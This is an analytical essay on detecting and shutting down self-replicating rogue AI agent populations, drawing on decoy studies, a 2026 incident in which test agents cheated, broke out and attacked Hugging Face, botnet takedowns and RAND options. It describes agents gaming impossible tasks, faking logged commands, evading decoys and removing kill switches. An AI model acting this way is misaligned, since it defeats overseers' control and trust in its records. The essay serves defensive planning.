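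Other decoys imitate servers that run AI models, which a replicator depends on directly. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four of these decoys, which recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses in 84 days. Most were automated scans, but some visitors tried to take over the server or use its model to operate tools. The security company Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its own decoys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers use other organisations' exposed models to run hacking agents without the owners' knowledge. A replicator could get free inference the same way, but it would risk connecting to a decoy. If 1% of the exposed servers were decoys, an agent that tried 100 at random would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one decoy.

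A decoy can also help identify the kind of agent attacking. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that require a written explanation before they release fake passwords. Models differ in how they write, and harnesses differ in details such as how long they wait for a slow command. The decoys identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. Some agents were told to give a false name, but their writing still offered clues.

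If the model is hosted, defenders know which company can cut off access to it. Finding the same combination of model and harness at several victims suggests that the attackers are related, though many unrelated agents use the same popular software. The decoy can collect this evidence only if the attacker stays long enough. *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoys whose replies come from a language model receive about 2.6 times as many requests from each attacker as simpler ones.

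Agents can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised 97% of common decoys when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% when it didn't. If copies communicate, one could pass such a description to all the others. Decoys also can't detect a replicator that rents its machines and never breaks into anything. The counts so far are of attackers that use AI, and perhaps few or none of them were replicators.

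### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly the parties involved noticed a large group of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Three researchers, one of them from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed records of about 1,300 agent runs.

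OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that received one tended to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared service for installing software into a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, contrary to early reports that they were after the answers to the test.

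The agents depended on OpenAI for their models and computers. Outside the company, they used passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally published. OpenAI (2026) found that they had used accounts on four outside services during the attack, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. Many of the runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The main coordinators stopped too, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

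The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to get replacement computing power. They were therefore not replicators. They had broken out but not fully escaped, since somebody at OpenAI could have switched off the machines they ran on. They should have been easier to detect than replicators, because one company owned the machines and had records of nearly everything they did.

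OpenAI nevertheless took weeks to recognise what was happening. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to the hacking test and decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of the software service. It repairs the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
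| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |

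OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers 12 days after they reached the internet and 23 days after the first alert. By contrast, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system detected the intrusion by connecting several signals in the company's security data.

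Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose agents were behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know they had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. If the companies had compared these details when they spoke on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

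The first alert shows that detection can fail even when the equipment works. A test that asks agents to hack software will naturally set off security alarms, which makes a serious alarm easy to dismiss. OpenAI also acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

The agents' own records were not completely reliable either. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the runs it analysed, where the record showed one action but the agent had performed another. All the examples were small experiments, but a replicator with more practice might fake commands routinely, so a supplier's records are better evidence than a log the agent can alter.

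### Identifiers and reporting duties

The newsletter Hyperdimensional proposes giving every agent a permanent, unique identifier. For most agents, it would lead back to a responsible person, much like the register of copies that Blycha and colleagues propose. Hyperdimensional expects some agents to have no human owner, and would give them identifiers too. Those that obeyed the law could trade with ordinary businesses, which would give them a reason to identify themselves. An agent that committed crimes could lose that access and have its money frozen.

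A criminal replicator would have no such reason and could claim to be a person, so Hyperdimensional's system would also require unique identifiers for human users. Under the newsletter's proposal, people could still speak anonymously online, possibly by proving that they are human without giving a name, but anonymous customers could not rent computing power on a large scale. If every large cloud company followed this rule, a missing identifier would expose an unregistered replicator that tried to rent a big machine, but the rule would not detect one that used a borrowed name, a stolen machine or a careless host.

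Incident reporting laws apply only after somebody has found a problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. Neither deadline would have exposed the agents at OpenAI any sooner, because OpenAI took 12 days to make the connection, then informed Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

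California's law also defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt. An agent that quietly rents servers and copies itself might not count.

A replicator with no registered owner could avoid both laws. If it runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the model's developer may never learn that it exists. The cloud company might notice it, but these laws require developers, not hosts or payment companies, to report. California lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim or a hired worker could alert the state. To find replicators without owners, legislators would have to require the companies that supply them to report too, much as banks already have to report suspicious payments. The government office that received those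 reports would then face the same problem of false alarms.

### What wide monitoring costs

If companies closed every account that failed the single test described above, they would cut off almost 10,000 innocent customers a month to stop 95 replicators. Some of those customers would lose a website or a business that depended on it. People who hide their identity for good reasons, such as journalists' sources or victims of stalking, would be wrongly cut off more often than other customers because they look more like replicators.

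False alarms can obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A smaller company without suitable hardware might have had to wait for a provider to make an exception.

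Monitoring fewer customers can be as effective as adding a second test. Suppose all 100 replicators need large machines and only 10,000 customers rent them. Testing only those customers would flag 95 replicators and 99 innocent customers, so about half the alarms would be real. The other 990,000 customers would not have to be checked. But finding replicators that run small models would still mean monitoring far more customers or waiting for a more specific sign.

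Companies can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. After one weak signal, a host could ask for proof of identity or temporarily limit how many new machines the customer can rent. That would slow a replicator's growth while delaying most innocent customers by a few minutes. The host could wait to close the account until a second, independent signal supports the first, and let the customer appeal to a person.

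Sharing needs limits too, because a list of suspected replicators could easily become a blacklist of people whom no company will serve. If one company wrongly adds a customer and ten others copy the entry, eleven companies may seem to agree when there is only one piece of evidence. Each entry should therefore state who observed what and when, and expire unless somebody confirms it.

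## Shutting down a population of copies

Copies keep replicating while defenders remove them. In the earlier example, each copy starts 0.4 others a day, and ordinary clean-up by machine owners and service providers removes 0.2 a day for each copy running. If a special team can find and remove 20 more copies a day, its work cancels the net growth when there are 100 copies. If the team starts when there are 80, it finishes in about eight days. If it starts at 120, it falls further behind every day, and after 20 days there are about 1,200 copies.

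A team that removes a fixed number of copies a day may clear a small population but fail against a larger one, which replaces its losses faster. A delay in detection can therefore make a manageable clean-up impossible. Past that point, defenders need to stop many copies at once, usually by shutting off something the copies depend on.

### What a single closure leaves behind

When a model provider cuts off a population, the copies that can use another model survive and, as in the earlier example, may restore the population to its previous size within weeks. If the survivors pass this access on to their copies, the whole population will have a second source, and cutting off the first provider again would achieve nothing. Similarly, when the drug maraviroc blocked one of the receptors HIV uses to enter cells, the rare virus that used another receptor took over.

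This happens whenever some copies have an advantage that their descendants inherit, even if none of the copies plans it. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents*, an essay built around an invented story, describes an agent that hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA it can't get past. Its descendants inherit the trick and get stuck less often. The story isn't evidence, but Zhou and Freeman found that small models installed other models more reliably when they inherited notes from earlier agents.

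Some advantages that help a copy survive a shutdown don't pass to its descendants. A copy may survive because the provider overlooked its account, which doesn't help its descendants if they have to open their own. A borrowed bank account might support ten copies but attract attention at a thousand. Defenders should therefore find out why some copies survived. The same closure may work again if those copies were lucky, but if they had a substitute for what was closed, the next closure has to include it.

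### Why doctors give three drugs at once

Doctors faced this problem with HIV. From 1987 they treated it with a single drug, AZT, and resistant virus often appeared within months. Since 1996 the standard treatment has usually combined three drugs.

This follows from the rates given earlier, about a billion infections a day and one new mutation in every three infections. HIV's genes are about 10,000 letters long, so a particular letter changes in roughly one infection in 30,000. It could change to any of three other letters, so each specific change occurs about once in 100,000 infections.

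The virus produces any specific change about 10,000 times a day, and one such change can be enough to resist a drug. Resisting two drugs takes two changes, which occur together about once in 10 billion infections, or once every ten days. Three changes occur together about once every million days, or 2,700 years.

This calculation only applies if the patient starts all three drugs together. If a doctor adds them one at a time, virus that resists the first drug multiplies before the second is added, and virus that resists both multiplies before the third, so the virus needs only one new change to resist each added drug.

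### Ten survivors or a thousand

Closing several of a replicator's dependencies at once works in the same way. Take a hosted-model replicator that rents its servers, so that each copy needs a server, a model and a way to pay. One copy in ten has a substitute for each of these. If the substitutes are independent, the share of copies that have all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

One copy in 1,000 survives, so 10 remain from a population of 10,000. Many more survive if the same copies tend to have all the substitutes, or if defenders close the dependencies one after another. If closures are t days apart, the number of survivors grows by a factor of e^(0.2·t) in each of the two gaps, so 10 × e^(0.4·t) copies remain after the last closure.

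| How defenders close the three dependencies | Copies left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All at once, with independent substitutes | 10 |
| All at once, but a well-prepared tenth of copies have each substitute 55% of the time and the rest 5% | 168 |
| All at once, but the same tenth of copies have all three substitutes | 1,000 |
| Three days apart, with independent substitutes | 33 |
| A week apart, with independent substitutes | 164 |
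| A week apart, and half the copies have the necessary substitute by each later closure | 4,100 |

The team that can remove 20 copies a day could deal with 10 or 33 survivors, but would fall behind in every other case. Even that may be optimistic, because the last few copies are likely to be the hardest to find.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. An agent careful enough to arrange a second model has probably thought about a second server too, and copies of the same parent will have made similar preparations. The last row shows the danger of giving planning agents time, because the first closure warns them and they can spend the following week seeking replacements for whatever defenders might close next.

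Closures also take effect at different speeds. A model provider can stop a copy at its next request, but a copy that can no longer pay may keep running until its next bill is due. If that bill is three weeks away, freezing the copy's money on the same day as the other closures adds little at first, except to stop the copy from buying a replacement.

The strongest argument for combining closures is that each one can remove a share of the copies that survived the others, while the harm to legitimate customers at most adds up. If each of three closures wrongly cuts off 1,000 customers, together they cut off at most 3,000. In the best case, the second and third closures reduce the surviving copies from 1,000 to 10.

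### Conficker: from 250 addresses a day to 50,000

Nobody has tried to shut down a population of AI agents. The closest experience comes from fighting worms and botnets, which are networks of hacked computers that an operator controls. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes one of the largest of these efforts.

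The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008 and infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a four-week-old patch. Every day, each infected computer calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author had to register only one of these addresses to reach the whole network. But researchers worked out how the worm produced the list, so they could register the addresses first.

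The security company FireEye had recently tried this against another botnet, Srizbi. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it ran short of money. Microsoft, security researchers and the registries that manage address endings such as .com shared the work against Conficker. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees. When the group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had registered every address for the next ten days.

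Four days later, a new version of Conficker appeared that could receive updates without using an address. Within weeks, researchers identified the next version, which would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 address endings. Infected computers could also update each other directly. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and the vast majority did.

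The larger list left little room for error. Each computer tried a random 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. With a million infected computers, about 10,000 would contact a single missed address in a day, and those could pass the update on. In March the group missed two addresses on the older, shorter list, and more computers upgraded to the new version. Nearly a million eventually upgraded.

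Most of the 15 group members the Rendon Group interviewed considered the effort a success because the author never gained full control of the network. But nobody knows what the author intended, and the publicity may have scared the author off. The only known use of the network was to install spam software and fake antivirus programs in April 2009.

The members also said their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million still had one of the early versions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million infections six years on, although the attackers had abandoned the network long before. National clean-up centres had made no measurable difference. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the computers also had the GameOver Zeus malware, which was a reason to clean them even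 though some internet providers may have thought a network without an operator wasn't worth the trouble.

### WannaCry's kill switch

Before doing any damage, each copy of the WannaCry worm tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer. On 12 May 2017, when the worm had already reached nearly 100 countries, a researcher registered the address to study the worm and accidentally stopped its spread (MalwareTech, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, 2017).

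DW's *Spread of global cyberattack curbed* (2017) noted that this did not help computers the worm had already locked. MalwareTech warned in an IBTimes UK interview that attackers could change the worm so that it no longer used his address. Two new versions appeared on 14 May. According to the security blog msuiche (2017), one used a different address, which the blog's author registered at once, and the other spread but was too damaged to lock files. The next day, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered an address for another version.

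Defenders were lucky that the working versions kept a kill switch. The damaged version had none, so registering an address could not stop it. The kill switches gave people time to install Microsoft's patch, but anyone able to edit the program could have removed them. An agent that can rewrite its own harness could also remove a built-in off switch, so the switch is useful mainly against replicators that don't know about it or have no reason to remove it.

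### Emotet's removal and return

Police had more to seize when they went after Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to hacked computers. It had infected 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021). In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to servers run by police, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

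Investigators also tried to stop the gang from rebuilding Emotet. A researcher who took part said they had found and taken all of the gang's backups, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021). On 25 April, the police used their control of the network to uninstall Emotet from every infected computer they could reach.

Emotet returned on 14 November. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers already infected with TrickBot. By the next day, Emotet was sending large amounts of malicious email again, according to security researchers at Unit 42.

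TrickBot had survived its own takedown. Security companies removed 94% of its core servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) counted more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. Defenders had in effect closed two routes three months apart, and the botnet that recovered helped to restore the other. Different gangs ran the two botnets, so this isn't an exact case of successive closures, but it shows how a partner outside the population can substitute for a route that has been closed.

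John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas in January 2021 that a takedown often succeeds only if police also arrest the main people behind the botnet and hold them for a long time. A population of self-replicating agents may have no such people to rebuild it after a takedown, but any surviving copies can rebuild it themselves.

### Which networks had a centre to seize

| Network | What defenders could seize | What happened afterwards |
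|---|---|---|
| Srizbi | Control servers at one facility, then a list of addresses | The operators regained control after about two weeks |
| Conficker, early versions | 250 addresses a day | The author lost most control, but millions of computers stayed infected |
| Conficker, later version | 50,000 addresses a day, but no centre for updates between computers | Infections fell from over a million in April 2009 to under 400,000 by December |
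| WannaCry | One address | The original version stopped spreading, but later working versions needed new addresses |
| Emotet | Several hundred servers run by one gang | It returned after almost ten months |
| TrickBot | Core servers, of which defenders removed 94% | It recovered and helped Emotet to return |

Having a centre made a quick takedown possible, but didn't make it permanent. Emotet's centre let police send their own instructions to every infected computer. The later version of Conficker had no centre, so defenders could still block addresses but couldn't prevent infected computers from updating each other.

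A replicator that runs on a hosted model resembles Emotet, because the model's provider answers every request and can cut off all the copies. A replicator that carries its own weights is harder to stop than any botnet in the table. A hacked computer that can't reach its botnet's operator usually waits for instructions, as a million Conficker machines did for years. A copy with its own model doesn't need instructions and can keep spreading, so defenders who cut its communications still have to remove it from every machine.

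### RAND's options of last resort

If ordinary takedowns failed and the copies threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

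The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics, but buildings weaken it. Metal walls without windows reduce the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse from one explosion is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake these for an attack and retaliate with their own weapons. The pulses would also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Vermeer concluded that this option may not be viable.

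The second option is to shut down the internet, and there are three ways to attempt it:

- Large network operators could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go. The US government would need control of nearly all of the largest operators, most of which are probably based abroad.
- The root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates web addresses into numbers, could stop working. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the US and the others are in allied countries, so this is more practical. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numbers and do without the system.
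- People could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these would do enormous damage to hospitals, banks and other services that rely on the internet. They would also only contain the AI, leaving people to organise its removal without the internet. Copies that run on a hosted model would stop when they lost contact with their provider, but copies with their own weights would keep running.

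The third option is counter-software. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and take up their computing power so that the AI couldn't use it. The other would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them. Governments could give a hunter whole data centres to run on, while the AI would have only what it could steal. But tight human control might restrict a hunter too much for it to win, and without that control it might become a second rogue AI. Digital vermin also replicate, so defenders would eventually have to remove them.

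Vermeer rated counter-software as more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. He considered none of the three reliable, even for a government willing to accept great damage. He recommended planning with other countries beforehand and, above all, preventing the situation. He based his preliminary analysis on existing studies and assumed an extremely capable AI. Against a less capable replicator, a measure such as disabling the root servers might work better, but the damage would be just as great and much harder to justify.

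### Would cutting off computing power be enough?

Hyperdimensional expects future groups of rogue AI agents to spread across dozens of cloud companies and become extremely difficult to dismantle. METR's threat model likewise found no decisive barrier to a rogue population's survival. Some people are confident that a rogue AI would be easy to stop by switching off the computers, and Hyperdimensional accepts this for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which never left OpenAI's machines.

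Getting dozens of companies to act is possible, however. The Conficker group persuaded registries in more than 100 countries to act within weeks. It could give each registry an exact list of addresses to block, whereas a cloud company would first have to work out which of its customers were replicators. That could take much longer than contacting the company.

Cutting off computing power can also help even if it doesn't reach every copy, because it limits how large the population can grow. Suppose 10,000 copies run on rented machines, and providers with 95% of the suitable machines remove the copies they host, leaving 500. If the remaining providers have no spare machines, the population stays at about 500, and competition for those machines may raise the rent. If they have room for 2,000 more copies, the population grows to 2,500 in about eight days and then stops growing.

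The optimists are therefore close to right about replicators that need several data-centre processors, as long as the main providers can recognise them, but wrong about replicators that run on a gaming card or a set of hacked television boxes. Nobody could cut off all the computers that can run a small model without shutting down much of the economy. To stop these smaller replicators, defenders would have to use several partial measures to bring R below 1 and keep it there, perhaps for years, which internet providers failed to do with Conficker.

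### Countries that won't cooperate

A shutdown that needs every country's agreement is likely to fail, but a copy rarely gets everything it needs from one country. If its server is in a country that ignores foreign requests and its model provider is in one that honors them, the provider can stop it. Defenders should therefore target a combination of services that no uncooperative country can replace in full. This doesn't work on a copy that runs its own weights on a machine in an uncooperative country and pays in cryptocurrency. Other countries could only block its connections or press that country's government to act.

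Political rivalry doesn't always prevent cooperation. The Conficker group had worried about China, but the Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the addresses. The main difficulties came from domestic law. Some national registries said they needed a court order to block an address that already had an owner, and a few said the request would break their countries' rules. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it.

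China's cooperation might also be essential in a larger crisis, according to exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran for RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Across four sessions, 50 people played senior US officials responding to a fictional cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world. Participants who suspected China had wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but responding to a rogue AI would require working with China to lock down networks. Participants thought it would be very hard to do both, and wanted a channel for discussing rogue agents with China before any crisis.

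Delay would be harmful here too, because the population in the running example grows fourfold in a week. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

### Who has the authority to act

The simplest authority for a shutdown is a contract. A cloud company or model provider can usually close a rule-breaking customer's account without going to court. Most of the closures in a combination could work this way, which is another reason to prefer them to entering other people's machines.

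Removing software from a victim's computer requires the owner's permission or legal authority. In 2023 the FBI took over the communications of Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Courthouse News reports that the FBI then used a search warrant to make infected computers download an uninstaller. As with Emotet, this removed only the botnet's own software, and owners still had to deal with anything else criminals had installed. An AI worm would be a harder case, because a court might have to authorise removing a program that changes from one machine to the next.

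The Conficker group had no official authority. Its members were mostly volunteers from companies and universities, and registries took down suspicious websites without any regulator's supervision. The registries sometimes closed a legitimate site, but restored it promptly when the owner complained. The Rendon Group considered the error rate surprisingly low, but some analysts said the Chinese authorities had taken over addresses that already had owners without first checking who the owners were.

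That informal approach would be riskier with AI agents. A blocked web address is easy to restore, but a business may permanently lose customers if its provider shuts down its servers for a week. Shutdowns should therefore expire unless somebody renews them, and a named official or company should be responsible for correcting mistakes. Hyperdimensional warns that a ban on all agents without human owners would push the law-abiding ones into crime. A takedown that targets one harmful population largely avoids this problem.

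Acting simultaneously also requires secrecy, which is hard to keep when many people take part. By late March 2009, the Conficker group's mailing list had at least 300 members, and some worried that the worm's author was reading it. Defenders against self-replicating AI agents could agree on procedures and contacts openly, but share the targets and the date only with the companies that have to act.

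No plan for shutting down a population of copies existed when RAND ran its exercises. Participants thought the US government had little ability to shut down selected systems itself and would depend on the companies that built and ran them. Participants wanted a way to identify, track and switch off compromised systems, along with backups for essential services and a means of communication that the agents couldn't intercept. The exercises collected opinions about one extreme scenario and didn't test whether any of these measures would work. A useful next step would be for a cloud company, a model provider and a payment company to try to shut down a set of harmless test agents at the same hour, then count how many were still running the next day.
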